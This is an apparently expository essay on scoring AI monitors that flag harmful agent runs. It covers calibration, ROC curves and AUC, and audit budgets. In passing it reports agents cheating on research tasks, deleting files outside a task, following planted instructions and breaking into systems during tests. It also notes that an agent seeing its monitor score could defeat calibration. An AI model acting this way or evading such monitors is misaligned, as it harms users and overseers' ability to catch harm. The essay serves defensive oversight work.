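# Calibration versus discrimination in AI monitor verdicts under limited audit budgets

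## Monitors, verdicts and audit budgets

An AI monitor is a system, usually a language model or a classifier, that reads an AI agent's activity and scores how suspicious it is. The agent is a language model working in a loop. It reads the record so far, writes text or calls a tool (a shell command, a web request, an email), reads the result, and repeats until the task ends. One such task is called a run. Companies now let agents do a great deal of work that nobody watches, and a small part of it does harm. The user may intend the harm, the agent may follow an instruction planted in a web page, or the agent may go further than anyone asked, for instance by deleting someone else's files.

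People usually check only a very small part of what the monitor flags. How much these checks help depends on the calibration and discrimination of the monitor's scores. A monitor is calibrated if its stated probabilities match actual frequencies, so that 2% of the runs it scores at 2% are harmful. Discrimination is the extent to which it scores harmful runs higher than harmless ones. A monitor can be calibrated without discriminating at all, which makes it nearly useless for finding harmful runs when harm is rare and few runs can be checked.

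### From a run to a verdict

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, break a monitor down into the part of the record it receives, the messages at which it evaluates the run, and the function that produces the score. In their experiments, scores lie between 1 and 10, and each is the average of several outputs from the same monitor. The verdict is either flag or pass. Whoever deploys the monitor picks a threshold, and the monitor flags a run as soon as any message in it scores at or above that threshold. A run's score is therefore, in effect, the highest score among its messages.

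The monitor itself doesn't determine the threshold for flagging a run. Lowering the threshold makes the monitor flag more runs, both harmful and harmless. Pramod and colleagues base the choice on how many false alarms human reviewers have time for. They assume that the deployer has a fixed budget for false alarms, and they look for the monitor that catches the most harmful runs within it.

A monitor's flag can lead to an automatic block or an audit. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, runs a classifier in its coding agent, Claude Code, that blocks suspicious actions before they execute, with no person involved. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a wrong block results in only a single retry, because the agent usually finds another way to do the job. An audit is a slower, more reliable check of a flagged run, and it takes far more effort than a retry.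 Usually a person goes through the record and decides whether anything harmful happened. The audit budget is the number, or share, of runs that people can audit in a given period.

Audits can also go wrong. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that human reviewers dismissed some automated flags on training environments as false positives, and that flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

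### Why people read so little

In Anthropic's monitoring of its own internal agents, the last automated stage passes about 50 runs a week to researchers for manual review, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of that report.

A one-off review in the same document was narrower still. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that contractors generated about 133 million exchanges with Claude models while the filters against biological weapons were off. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 go through every human turn, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts. Anthropic's own teams accounted for 757 of these, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts, 92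 in total, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The article doesn't mention anyone reading transcripts that the model had passed, and without such a check nobody can say how many harmful ones it missed.

Hiring more reviewers has limited benefit. Some of the work needs expertise. In *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) give the example of a bank whose agents take on new clients, where a reviewer has to decide whether a flagged agent made a defensible judgment or a discriminatory one. They also point to computer security, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss the ones that matter.

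People also become less attentive as they review more items. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a coding study in which a vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers and, once in each session, replaced an ordinary permission prompt (the agent's request for approval before it acts) with a plainly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. People caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The comparison with the classifier deserves some caution because Anthropic has a product to promote, the testers were not working on their own code, and the company doesn't report how often either the testers or the classifier rejected harmless commands. The decline over a session also compares different testers, since each saw only one dangerous command. Still, fatigue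 would produce this pattern, and it fits ordinary use, in which people approve 97% of prompts. If people review each item less well when they have to review everything, there is a case for giving them a few selected runs and enough time for each.

Even the cases selected for review can be too many for people to handle. Anthropic's reviewers had to rule on every flagged training environment, and Anthropic reports that by spring 2026 faults were appearing faster than staff could filter or fix them. Human code review has also become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Staff then triage some cases by judgment. Anthropic acknowledged in its February 2026 Risk Report that its staff are less likely to investigate failures that are rare and have no clear path to catastrophe.

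The monitor may also read only part of the traffic. ai.rud.is lists sampling rates for Anthropic's internal traffic that range from full coverage of some agent activity to 0.2% and 0.02% for other kinds. If a monitor reads 0.2% of some traffic and catches 90% of the harm in what it reads, it catches 0.18% of the harm in that traffic. Such gaps can delay detection. Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests in 2026, and a letter from US Representative Casar's office notes that the earliest case, in April, went undetected for roughly three months, until Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts.

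### A hundred thousand runs

Suppose a monitor reads everything and every audit gives the right answer. A company's agents complete 100,000 runs, of which 20 are harmful, and its staff can audit 1,000 of them. The base rate, the share of runs that are harmful, is 0.02%.

Real base rates vary widely, and for most kinds of harm nobody knows them. When Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.8 read about 1,600 transcripts of research agents, it found attempts at cheating in 39, or 2.4%, which is about 120 times the rate in the example. At 2.4%, 2,400 of the 100,000 runs would be harmful, and 1,000 audits could not cover them all even with a perfect monitor. But cheating on a research task is a fairly mild harm, and more serious harms are presumably much rarer. Benchmarks are a poor guide to base rates because their makers need plenty of harmful cases to test on. In one main part of the collection that Pramod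 and colleagues built, about half the runs (582 of 1,165) are harmful.

Now take a monitor, B, with a threshold at which it flags exactly 1,000 runs, 18 of them harmful. Staff audit all 1,000. Every verdict has one of four outcomes, depending on what the monitor did and what the run really was:

| | Harmful runs (20) | Harmless runs (99,980) |
|---|---:|---:|
| B flags | 18 true positives | 982 false positives |
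| B passes | 2 false negatives | 98,998 true negatives |

Four counts give three rates that matter for the auditors.

The detection rate is the share of harmful runs that the monitor flags, here 18 of 20, or 90%. Statisticians call it the true-positive rate, and machine-learning researchers often call it recall. The remaining 10% is the false-negative rate.

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless runs that the monitor flags: 982 of 99,980, or about 0.98%.

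Precision is the share of flagged runs that are harmful: 18 of 1,000, or 1.8%.

It is easy to mix up the last two. B raises a false alarm on fewer than one harmless run in a hundred, and yet more than 98 of every hundred flags are false alarms. Both statements describe the same 982 runs. The false-positive rate divides them by all the harmless runs, of which there are very many, and the share of false alarms divides them by the flags. (The base rate drives the gap between the two.)

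Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is no help. B gets 99,016 of 100,000 verdicts right, about 99.0%, but a monitor that passed every run would score 99.98% and catch nothing.

A detection rate means little without the false-positive rate. The classifier in Claude Code shows the trade-off between the two. Its fast first stage flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of a small set of real cases in which the agent had overstepped. A slower second stage, which reconsiders only what the first one flags, cut the false-positive rate to 0.4% but raised the share of misses to 17%, Anthropic reports. These rates are per action and don't apply directly to whole runs. If errors were independent, a 0.4% false-positive rate would give a run with 50 classified actions about an 18% chance of at least one false flag.

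The audit budget limits which part of this trade-off is usable. Pramod and colleagues report detection rates at false-positive rates below 10%. In the example, a monitor near that limit would raise almost 10,000 false alarms, ten times what the staff can audit. A smaller budget can also greatly reduce detection. In *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a test of fraud detection for agents that spend money, the same pipeline had a detection rate of 69% at a review budget of 20%, 44% at both 10% and 5%, and 26% at 1%. Monitor B is invented, and its 90% detection rate at a budget of 1% is optimistic by comparison.

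### A monitor that is right and finds nothing

Monitor A gives every run the same score, a 0.02% probability of being harmful. Anyone who knew the base rate could build it without reading a single run. Its scores are also exactly calibrated, because 20 of the 100,000 runs are harmful, which is 0.02%.

No threshold makes A's scores useful, because a threshold of 0.02% or lower flags all 100,000 runs and any higher one flags none. Real monitors can have a milder form of this problem. In *Agentic Commerce Bench*, so many harmless sessions shared the highest score that keeping wrongful blocks strictly under 1% required a threshold above every score in the data, which would have blocked nothing. Because A gives every run the same score, the staff can only choose their 1,000 audits at random.

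Each harmful run then has a 1 in 100 chance of being drawn. With 20 harmful runs, the audits catch 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 on average, and in about 82% of draws they catch none (0.99^20 ≈ 0.82). The detection rate and the false-positive rate both average 1% because the staff are picking runs at random. Precision equals the base rate, 0.02%.

B catches 90 times as many harmful runs as A for the same number of audits. The staff would have to audit 90,000 runs from A's random draw to expect to find 18 harmful ones. B achieves this even though 982 in 1,000 of its flags are false if each flag is read as a claim that the run is harmful. B doesn't need to output probabilities. A score from 1 to 10 that doesn't correspond to a frequency would be enough, provided the 18 harmful runs scored near the top.

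So the auditors should prefer monitor B, even though most of its flags are wrong. The other monitor is almost useless to them, although its probabilities are right on average. The remaining questions are what B provides that correct probabilities alone do not, and whether a company would still need those probabilities for other decisions.

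## Calibration and what it leaves open

Monitor A gives every run the same 0.02%, and the auditors can do nothing with it even though it is calibrated. The exact definition of calibration explains why. Write S for the score of a randomly chosen run. A monitor is calibrated if

P(harmful | S = s) = s, for every score s that the monitor uses.

The calibration condition applies to all the runs that share a score, as a group. It doesn't require any single run to have a "true" probability of harm.

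The classical version comes from weather forecasting. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, imagines a very long sequence of daily forecasts. He takes the days on which the stated chance of rain was close to some value ω and finds the share p on which it rained. Plotting p against ω gives the forecaster's empirical calibration curve, and the forecaster is well calibrated if the curve is the diagonal, p = ω. Without the words "close to", the definition would be meaningless for a forecaster who never repeats a number. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, avoid this problem by restricting the forecaster to a fixed, finite set of numbers, as people do when they round to one decimal place.

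Calibration depends on the runs as well as the monitor. If the company moved monitor A to the research agents from the previous section, its 0.02% would be far too low as a probability of cheating, even though the monitor had not changed. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) makes the same point about LLM judges, which are language models that grade other models' answers.

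### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A reliability diagram is Dawid's curve drawn from limited data. The analyst sorts the runs into bins by score, often ten bins of equal width, and plots the share of harmful runs in each bin against the bin's average score. Points below the diagonal mean the monitor's scores are too high.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number:

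ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |h_m − s_m|

Here n_m is the number of runs in bin m, N is the total number of runs, h_m is the share of runs in the bin that are harmful, and s_m is the bin's average score. A survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), describes ECE as the most common calibration measure in deep learning. Ten equal bins are also common in safety work. *ProbGuard* (2026), for example, uses them to evaluate a system that estimates the risk of a language model's response while the model is still writing it.

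With rare harm this measure is close to useless. Take the 100,000 runs with 20 harmful ones again, and four invented monitors:

| Scores | ECE, ten equal bins | Usefulness to the auditors |
|---|---:|---|
| 0% for every run | 0.0002 | None |
| 0.2% for every run | 0.0018 | None |
| 0% for harmful runs, 0.02% for harmless ones | 0.00000004 | Worse than none |
| 60% for the 1,000 runs that monitor B flags, 0% for the rest | 0.0058 | Finds 18 of the 20 |

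The only useful monitor has the highest calibration error, and the one with the lowest error scores every harmful run below every harmless one.

ECE produces this result because it weights each bin by the number of runs in it and averages scores within bins. The 1,000 runs scored at 60% therefore get only 1% of the weight, even though their scores overstate the danger more than thirtyfold. All the scores in the third row fall into the lowest bin, from 0 to 10%, where the average score and the share of harmful runs agree almost exactly. ECE also measures absolute gaps, so a score of 0.2% where the actual rate is 0.02% adds less than 0.002, although it would lead a company to expect ten times as many harmful runs as there are.

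Other ways of binning help somewhat. Afrin and Shihab put the same number of cases in each bin. With ten bins, the runs that B flags would share the top bin with 9,000 others instead of with nearly all of them. For rare harm, it would make more sense to set each bin's upper limit at ten times its lower limit and to compare ratios instead of differences. But spreading 20 harmful runs over many bins leaves few in each, and labelling enough runs to fill the bins is expensive.

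Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, prefer the Kuiper statistic, which needs no bins. They sort the cases by score, keep a running sum of the gaps between outcome and score, and take the distance between the highest and lowest points it reaches. They weight each gap by the score, so mistakes at high scores count more. This weighting suits a monitor whose high scores trigger audits, but the sum is still divided by the total number of cases, so it stays small when few cases score high.

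### Calibration without separation, and the reverse

Any monitor that always states the base rate is perfectly calibrated. Let π be the base rate, and give every run the score π. Because the monitor uses only one score, calibration requires only that P(harmful | S = π) = π. Every run has S = π, so conditioning on it changes nothing, and P(harmful | S = π) = P(harmful) = π.

The score also carries no information about whether a run is harmful. Every run receives the score π, whether harmful or harmless, so the likelihood ratio (how many times more probable a score is for a harmful run than for a harmless one) is 1. By Bayes' rule, anyone who thought a run had probability π of being harmful before seeing the score should still think so afterwards.

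Dawid mentions this case in passing, noting that a forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day is calibrated, but that this doesn't make the forecasts good. The same applies to groups. If someone groups runs by the weekday they started on and scores each run with that weekday's share of harmful runs, the scores are also calibrated, but hardly more useful than monitor A's.

In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2023) describe a forecaster as sorting days into bins and labelling each bin with a number. Calibration requires only that the labels be right. Monitor B, for instance, sorts runs into 1,000 that it flags and 99,000 that it passes. If it labelled them 1.8% and 0.002%, it would be as well calibrated as A. So would a perfect monitor that gave 100% to the 20 harmful runs and 0% to all the others. Calibrated monitors therefore range from worthless to perfect, depending on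 how well they sort the runs.

A monitor can also sort runs well when its scores are poorly calibrated. Suppose it scores every harmful run 0.61 and every harmless run 0.60. The ECE is about 0.60, and anyone who read the scores as probabilities would expect about 60,000 harmful runs instead of 20. But a threshold of 0.61 flags exactly the 20 harmful runs, so the auditors could check all of them and have 980 audits left.

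This monitor is fragile in practice. A threshold of 0.5 would flag all 100,000 runs, and rounding the scores to one decimal place would give every run a score of 0.6, making the monitor useless. Its users therefore have to keep the second decimal place and find the right threshold.

### Calibrated on any sequence

Monitor A needs to know the base rate, but Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing it. They treat forecasting as a game against Nature, which picks a sequence of rainy and dry days while the forecaster picks a method. Any method that doesn't randomise does badly on some sequence, but a randomised method can bring the stated probabilities arbitrarily close to the actual frequencies on every sequence.

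The calibration score after t rounds is the weighted average of the squared gaps between each forecast p and the frequency of rain on the days with that forecast. The weight for each p is the share of rounds in which it was used. Foster and Vohra show in their 2011 restatement that some randomised rule eventually brings this score below any chosen ε with probability greater than 1 − ε. This holds for every sequence of outcomes, even one that depends on past forecasts.

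Randomising is necessary because an opponent can exploit a forecast that it sees in advance. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) gives the example of an agent who controls the event and makes it happen exactly when the forecast is below 50%, so that every forecast is wrong by at least 50 points. Oakes (1985) used a similar construction against forecasters who don't randomise, in which the chance of rain depends on the forecast but never equals it. The 2022 paper explains that calibration can be guaranteed only if the forecaster and the agent choose without knowing each other's decision. An AI agent that could read its score before acting would break that condition.

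The 2011 proof starts with a game in which Nature must announce its strategy first, including the odds of any coin flips. The forecaster can then work out the chance of rain on each day, given what has happened so far, and state it rounded to the nearest multiple of 1/k. Over enough rounds, the frequencies of rain settle close to the stated numbers, and the expected calibration score is at most 1/k. The forecaster can achieve this against every strategy that Nature might announce. By the minimax theorem, a basic result about games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, there is therefore a single randomised strategy that achieves the same score without any announcement.

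A good calibration record is therefore weak evidence of competence. Foster and Vohra write that nobody could use this criterion to tell a forecaster with no meteorological knowledge from one who knew the true distribution. Stricter checks, such as requiring calibration on even-numbered days alone or on days that follow rain, catch some uninformative forecasts but don't fully solve the problem. Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra showed that a forecasting scheme can satisfy any countable list of such checks. Sandroni also showed that if a test ends after finitely many rounds and a forecaster with the true probabilities passes it with high probability, someone who knows nothing can pass it with that same probability on every sequence.

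Bad calibration still matters. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain every day, when it rains on half the days, is making an error that can be seen in the record. Foster and Hart likewise maintain that calibration is useful even though it doesn't identify experts. They would test expertise with the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. The 1998 theorem also concerns the long run, and its forecaster learns the outcome after every round. A company that audits 1,000 of 100,000 runs doesn't learn every outcome, so it couldn't apply the procedure unchanged.

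Sandroni's result is less discouraging for auditors than it sounds, because it covers only tests that a forecaster with the true probabilities would pass. Suppose a company plants 20 harmful runs and counts how many land among the monitor's 1,000 highest scores. If nothing in the records distinguished harmful runs from harmless ones, even a forecaster with the true probabilities would fail, so the result doesn't cover this test. It would be an unfair test of honesty, but a truthful monitor that can't find harmful runs is of no use to the auditors.

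### Recalibration

If a monitor sorts cases well but attaches the wrong probabilities to them, an analyst can recalibrate its scores. The analyst takes past scores with known outcomes, fits a function g from scores to probabilities, and reports g(s) in place of s. Dawid gives the simplest case, in which it rained on 20% of the days when a forecaster said 30%, so a listener might read the next 30% as 20%. He doubted that forecasters could coherently do this to their own daily forecasts, because a coherent Bayesian already expects to be calibrated, whatever the record shows. His objection doesn't apply to a company that corrects a monitor's scores from outside.

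A language-model monitor's scores need to be calibrated against outcomes before anyone can read them as probabilities. A 7 on the 1-to-10 scale of Pramod and colleagues means that the monitor rated the run more suspicious than one it scored 6, but it doesn't correspond to 70% or any other percentage. Asking the model for a percentage makes the output look more like a probability, but someone still has to compare those percentages with outcomes.

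Platt scaling, which John Platt introduced in 1999, fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters. For a score between 0 and 1, the formula that Afrin and Shihab use is

g(s) = σ(a × logit(s) + b)

where logit(s) = ln(s / (1 − s)) is the log-odds and σ turns log-odds back into a probability. The slope a stretches or compresses the scores and b shifts them all up or down. The analyst chooses both to make the observed outcomes as probable as possible. On a 1-to-10 scale one can put the score itself in place of the logit. With a = 1 and b = −12, for example, a score of 10 becomes 11.9%, a 5 becomes 0.09% and a 1 becomes 0.002%. (These parameters are invented.)

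Temperature scaling is a simpler related method that divides the log-odds by a single positive number T. Because it can't also add a constant, a score above 0.50 always stays above 0.50, so no value of T can correct the monitor that gives harmless runs 0.60.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. It starts from the observed frequency at each score and, wherever a score has a lower frequency than the score below it, merges the two and gives both their average. Suppose auditors have checked 100 runs at each of the scores 6, 7 and 8 and found 1, 3 and 2 harmful runs, respectively. Isotonic regression leaves the 6 at 1% and gives both the 7 and the 8 2.5%.

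These methods affect the ranking differently. If g is strictly increasing, every run keeps its place, and a threshold of g(t) on the new scores flags the same runs as a threshold of t on the old ones. The detection rate, the false-positive rate and the list of runs to audit therefore stay the same. Platt scaling with a positive slope has this property, and so does temperature scaling. Isotonic regression can lose part of the ranking because it can give different scores the same value. In the example, auditors with time for 100 runs could no longer tell the 7s from the 8s and would have to choose at random among 200, unless they had kept the original scores to break ties.

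Afrin and Shihab measured this loss on eight judges. Before recalibration, a randomly chosen correct answer outscored a randomly chosen wrong one 61.1% of the time, counting ties as half. Isotonic regression lowered this to 58.9%, and Platt scaling lowered it to 58.8%. A strictly increasing map can't lower this figure, but in about a fifth of the Platt fits the slope had collapsed to almost zero, so the map gave nearly the same probability to every answer, as monitor A does. They attribute the collapses to samples of 24 answers in which nearly all were right or nearly all were wrong. Audit data on rare harm will be similarly one-sided unless the company deliberately adds harmful runs.

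The threshold has to change when calibration changes the scores. In one of their tests, Afrin and Shihab accepted an answer if the judge's confidence was at least 0.5, and they kept that threshold after Platt scaling. The scaling moved many scores below 0.5, so the judge accepted 37% of answers instead of 74%, and the average loss from its decisions rose from 0.507 to 0.728 on their scale.

### How well calibrated are language-model judges?

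LLM judges tested in 2025 were mostly overconfident. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs of answers, one correct and the other subtly wrong. The judge picked an answer and stated its confidence. Qwen3-235B-A22B did best, with 77.4% accuracy and an ECE of 11.8 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 had 64.3% accuracy and an ECE of 18.0 points, GPT-4o 49.7% and 39.3, and Mistral-Nemo 20.3% and 74.2. GPT-4o often stated a confidence between 90% and 100%, although it was right about half the time.

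Tian and colleagues tried two other ways of measuring the model's confidence. They asked the same question ten times and counted how often the most common answer came up, and they read the probability that the model assigned to its answer from its output. For GPT-4o, both were worse than asking the model how confident it was, with errors of 47.1 and 45.1 points.

Radharapu and colleagues looked inside the judge instead. They trained a probe, a simple linear model that reads the judge's internal activations and estimates the probability that its verdict is correct. The training data were about 23,000 comparisons from another collection. They then tested the probe on JudgeBench and on RewardBench, where the judges are right more often. The table gives the ECE for three of the judges:

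| Judge | JudgeBench, stated confidence | JudgeBench, probe | RewardBench, stated confidence | RewardBench, probe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 8B | 0.188 | 0.119 | 0.038 | 0.145 |
| Llama 70B | 0.145 | 0.077 | 0.045 | 0.067 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.107 | 0.059 | 0.027 | 0.106 |

The probe does better on the hard benchmark and worse on the easy one. Radharapu and colleagues explain that the judges claim high confidence everywhere, which is about right when nearly every verdict is correct. I expect monitors to seem well calibrated for the same reason, and the illusion to be stronger, because nearly every run is harmless.

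A monitor that called every run harmless with 99% confidence would be right 99.98% of the time, but its scores would imply 1,000 harmful runs in 100,000, fifty times the actual 20.

A correction that improves a judge's confidence scores on one kind of task may not work on another. Afrin and Shihab had eight small open models, with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters, grade answers in eight domains, including mathematics, coding and summarisation. The raw scores had an average ECE of 0.393. Platt scaling fitted on one domain and applied to another reduced this only to 0.371, and it increased the squared error in 34% of cases. Temperature scaling fitted on 16 labelled answers from the new domain reduced the average ECE to 0.254 and increased the squared error in 9% of cases. Each test used only 24 answers, so the averages are more reliable than any single result.

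Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger judge, gave better raw probabilities than the small models. Platt maps from other domains made its probabilities worse on average, but Platt scaling on 16 labels from the new domain improved them. Sixteen labels are enough there because right and wrong answers are both common. At a base rate of 0.02%, 16 randomly chosen runs would almost certainly include no harmful one, so they could not be used to fit a Platt map.

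All these judges grade answers. Guard models, which classify prompts and responses as safe or unsafe, are closer to monitors, although they don't read whole agent runs. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compared its guard, LLaDA-Guard, with several others on benchmarks that mix safe and unsafe text. Qwen3Guard ranked unsafe text best, averaging 94.1 out of 100 on a measure that combines precision and detection over all thresholds, against 92.7 for LLaDA-Guard. But its probabilities were less well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.138 against 0.088. The difference in ranking is small, and unsafe text is far more common in these benchmarks than harm is among real runs. Still, these figures give a team that only wants to audit the highest-ranked runs a reason to choose Qwen3Guard. The team could try to correct its probabilities later with a strictly increasing map, but no such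 map would improve LLaDA-Guard's ranking.

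## Discrimination and the ROC curve

Monitor B is useful because it ranks harmful runs near the top of the list, whatever their exact scores. To measure how well a monitor does this, an analyst can lower the threshold from the highest score to the lowest and plot the detection rate against the false-positive rate as both rise. The resulting plot is the ROC curve, short for "receiver operating characteristic", a term from radar engineering in the Second World War.

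### Building the curve

Here are nine invented runs, four harmful and five harmless, sorted by score. Each row gives the two rates when the threshold equals that row's score, so the monitor flags that run and every run above it.

| Score | Run | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 9.4 | Harmful | 25% | 0% |
| 8.8 | Harmless | 25% | 20% |
| 8.1 | Harmful | 50% | 20% |
| 7.0 | Harmful | 75% | 20% |
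| 5.6 | Harmless | 75% | 40% |
| 4.9 | Harmless | 75% | 60% |
| 4.2 | Harmful | 100% | 60% |
| 3.0 | Harmless | 100% | 80% |
| 1.4 | Harmless | 100% | 100% |

The curve starts in the bottom left corner, where the threshold is above every score and the monitor flags nothing. As the threshold drops, each of the four harmful runs moves the curve up by a quarter, and each of the five harmless runs moves it right by a fifth. A perfect monitor's curve would go straight up to 100% and then straight across. If a harmful and a harmless run share a score, no threshold can separate them, so the curve slants up and to the right. Monitor A's curve is a single slanted line from the bottom left corner to the top right. Auditors who pick runs at random land, on average, on the same line.

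Only the order of the scores matters, so the monitor that scored harmful runs 0.61 and harmless ones 0.60 has a perfect curve.

The ROC curve doesn't depend on the base rate either. Suppose the list had a thousand copies of each of the five harmless runs, for a total of 4 harmful runs and 5,000 harmless ones. A threshold of 7.0 would still catch 75% of the harmful runs and flag 20% of the harmless ones, so that point on the curve wouldn't move. But it would now flag 3 harmful runs and 1,000 harmless ones, and precision would fall from 75% to 0.3%. A precision-recall curve, which plots precision against the detection rate, would therefore change. This is why a benchmark in which half the runs are harmful can still produce an informative ROC curve, provided its harmless runs resemble those in real use.

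### The area under the curve

AUC, the area under the ROC curve, reduces the curve to one number. In the example, each harmless run adds a vertical strip one fifth wide and as tall as the share of harmful runs that score above that run. From the top of the list down, the heights are 25%, 75%, 75%, 100% and 100%. They average 75%, so the AUC is 0.75.

Counting pairs gives the same answer. Four harmful and five harmless runs make 20 pairs, and in 15 of them the harmful run has the higher score. This holds for any list, because the height of each strip is already a share of pairs. If S₁ is the score of a random harmful run and S₀ the score of a random harmless one, then

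AUC = P(S₁ > S₀) + ½ P(S₁ = S₀).

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, presented this interpretation of the area to radiologists. They credit Green and Swets with linking the area to the probability of a correct ranking, and Bamber with the further link to the Wilcoxon statistic, which statisticians use to test whether values in one group tend to be larger than in another. The result holds for any distribution of scores. In their example, a reader rated brain scans of 58 normal and 51 abnormal patients from 1 to 5. Of the 2,958 pairs of one normal and one abnormal patient, the reader ranked 2,642 correctly, counting ties as half, so the AUC is 0.893.

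The 61.1% that Afrin and Shihab measured before recalibration is an AUC of 0.611. Monitor A has an AUC of 0.5, the same as random guessing. The invented monitor with the lowest calibration error has an AUC of 0, because it scored every harmful run below every harmless one. AUC doesn't depend on the base rate, because every pair contains one harmful and one harmless run, however rare harmful runs are.

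### The best possible ranking

A result that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933 identifies the best ranking for a given amount of information. Suppose that records come in four kinds, and that someone knows how common each kind is among harmful and harmless runs:

| The record shows | Share of harmful runs | Share of harmless runs | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Deletion of files outside the task | 30% | 0.1% | 300 |
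| Data sent to an unknown address | 40% | 1% | 40 |
| An unusual tool | 20% | 10% | 2 |
| Nothing remarkable | 10% | 88.9% | 0.11 |

Suppose the false-positive rate can be at most 1%. A monitor that starts with the most common sign of harm flags every run that sends data to an unknown address. This catches 40% of the harmful runs and uses up the whole 1%. A monitor that starts with the sign that has the highest likelihood ratio flags all the deletions first, which catches 30% of the harmful runs and uses only 0.1%. With the remaining 0.9%, it can flag a random 90% of the runs that send data, which adds another 36% and brings its detection rate to 66%.

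The Neyman-Pearson lemma is the general version. Write f₁(x) for the probability of record x among harmful runs and f₀(x) for its probability among harmless ones, and let

Λ(x) = f₁(x) / f₀(x).

Among all rules whose false-positive rate is at most α, the rule that flags the records with the highest Λ has the highest detection rate. (It may have to choose at random among records exactly at the threshold, as in the example.) This is because Λ is the amount of detection gained per unit of false positives. If a rule flags some records with a low Λ and passes others with a higher one, swapping them while keeping the false-positive rate the same increases detection. No other ranking of the same records therefore has a higher ROC curve than the ranking by Λ at any false-positive rate.

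The lemma also clarifies how discrimination relates to correct probabilities. With base rate π, Bayes' rule gives

P(harmful | x) = πΛ(x) / (πΛ(x) + 1 − π),

which rises whenever Λ(x) rises. A monitor that reported the true probability of harm given everything in the record would thus be calibrated and would also have the best possible ROC curve. Monitor A is calibrated too, but it reports the true probability given nothing in the record.

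In practice nobody knows f₁. It is also a mixture over every kind of harm, so a ranking that is best for one mixture can be poor for another.

### Two monitors with the same AUC

The lemma is about whole curves. If one monitor's curve is above another's everywhere, its AUC is also higher. But real curves often cross, and then AUC may not show which monitor is better for the auditors.

Two more invented monitors, C and D, both give harmless runs normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Scores for harmful runs are also normal, with mean 1.81 and standard deviation 1 under C, and mean 2.87 and standard deviation 2 under D. With these distributions, AUC = Φ(μ / √(1 + σ²)), where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the harmful scores and Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. Both monitors have an AUC of 0.90.

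The detection rate at a threshold t is 1 − Φ((t − μ)/σ). A false-positive rate of 0.1% requires t = 3.09. At that threshold, C's detection rate is 1 − Φ(1.28), about 10%, and D's is 1 − Φ(0.11), about 46%. The table gives other rates, with the number of false alarms among the 99,980 harmless runs in the running example.

| False-positive rate | False alarms | C detects | D detects |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
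| 0.01% | 10 | 3% | 34% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 10% | 46% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 30% | 61% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 70% | 79% |
| 50% | 50,000 | 96% | 92% |

Staff with time for about 1,000 audits would find 6 of the 20 harmful runs with C and 12 with D. With time for only about 100, they would find 2 with C and 9 with D.

D's scores for harmful runs are more spread out than C's. Many are higher than almost any harmless run's score, and these are the runs the auditors find. Others are very low, with 7.6% of harmful runs scoring below the typical harmless run under D, compared with 3.5% under C. These low scores cancel out D's advantage at the top when the AUC is calculated. The two curves cross at a false-positive rate of about 23%. C detects more harmful runs beyond that point, but by then the staff would face about 23,000 false alarms.

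AUC weights all false-positive rates equally. The range from 0 to 1% is one hundredth of the plot's width, so performance there can add at most 0.01 to a monitor's AUC. In that range, the areas under C's and D's curves differ by only 0.003. A monitor with a lower AUC can even detect more at low false-positive rates. If D's harmful scores had a mean of 2.0 instead of 2.87, its AUC would drop to 0.81, but it would still detect 44% at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 30% for C.

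D also shows that a higher score isn't always more suspicious. A score below −4 is about nine times as probable for a harmful run as for a harmless one, so by the lemma, D's users should flag these runs before many with middling scores. The gain would be tiny here, since only about 3 in 10,000 harmful runs score below −4, but an analyst who looked only at high scores would miss the pattern.

### Measures for a small budget

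The simplest alternative is to report the detection rate at a fixed, low false-positive rate, which should be close to what the auditors can handle. At 10%, the limit that Pramod and colleagues use, C and D have fairly similar detection rates of 70% and 79%. At 0.1%, D's detection rate is more than four times C's. It also helps to report several points, because it is easy to choose a single point badly or to pick one that flatters the monitor.

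Partial AUC is the area under the ROC curve between a false-positive rate of 0 and some limit α. Dividing it by α gives the average detection rate over that range. With a limit of 1%, the average is about 21% for C and 54% for D. Like the full AUC, this average can be read as a ranking probability, except that the harmless run is drawn from the 1% of harmless runs that the monitor scores as most suspicious. Some papers don't divide by α, so a partial AUC is hard to interpret unless the paper states the limit and the scaling.

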